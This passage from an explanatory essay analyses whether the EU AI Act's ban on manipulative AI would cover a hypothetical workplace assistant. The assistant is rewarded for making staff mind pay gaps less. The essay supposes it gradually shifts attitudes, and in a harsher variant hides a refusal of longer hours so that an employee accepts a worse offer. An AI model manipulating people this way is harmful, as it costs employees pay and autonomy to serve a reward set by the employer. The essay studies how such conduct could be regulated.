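Whether this counts as a manipulative technique is debatable. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines do not require human intent to deceive, so the company can't escape the ban just by saying that nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at subtle influence that people don't notice, and a gradual change in attitudes fits that description well.

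However, choosing what to tell people does not by itself count as manipulation. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the guidelines as calling the use of AI to personalize advertisements "not inherently manipulative", provided it doesn't use techniques that undermine people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities. DLA Piper also reports an exception for lawful persuasion, which may appeal to reason and emotion but must explain the system's objectives and how it works. An assistant that told staff its score rises when they mind pay gaps less would have a much better claim to this exception than one that didn't tell them.

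The Act's ban also applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A change of attitude alone is not a decision. An employee who accepts a lower salary offer than they would have before has made a decision, but the case is weaker if they just never ask for a raise, although they may lose as much money.

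The threshold of significant harm is probably the largest obstacle. If the poorer colleague's pay would have stayed at 30 anyway, persuasion causes them no loss that a court could easily measure. If they would otherwise have negotiated a rise to 35, the loss would add up over the years and might well be significant, but to prove it they would need to know what staff without the assistant negotiated. DLA Piper quotes the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* as placing systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm "in principle outside the scope of the prohibitions". The guidelines also recommend a narrow interpretation, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

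So the mild version of this case would probably be legal. A harsher version might not be, for example if the assistant repeatedly hid the company's refusal to give an employee longer hours, and that employee then accepted a bad offer. If the assistant focused on the lowest-paid staff, a separate ban on exploiting people's social or economic situation might apply. That ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

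The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This may stop a company from measuring employees' resentment through their faces or voices, though presumably not from asking about it in a survey. The Commission expects suppliers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. It also notes that a system the Act permits may still be illegal under other laws, such as those on employment or data protection.

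A rule would probably have to regulate the assistant's objective instead of its messages. It could forbid employers to reward an assistant for changes in attitudes that the assistant can cause, and it could be part of a law or a developer's conditions of use. An inspector could check what a company rewards far more easily than judge a year of polite, accurate answers. The rule would also have to cover how the company chooses between versions of the assistant, because a manager who always keeps whichever version leaves staff most contented rewards persuasion even if no score includes it.
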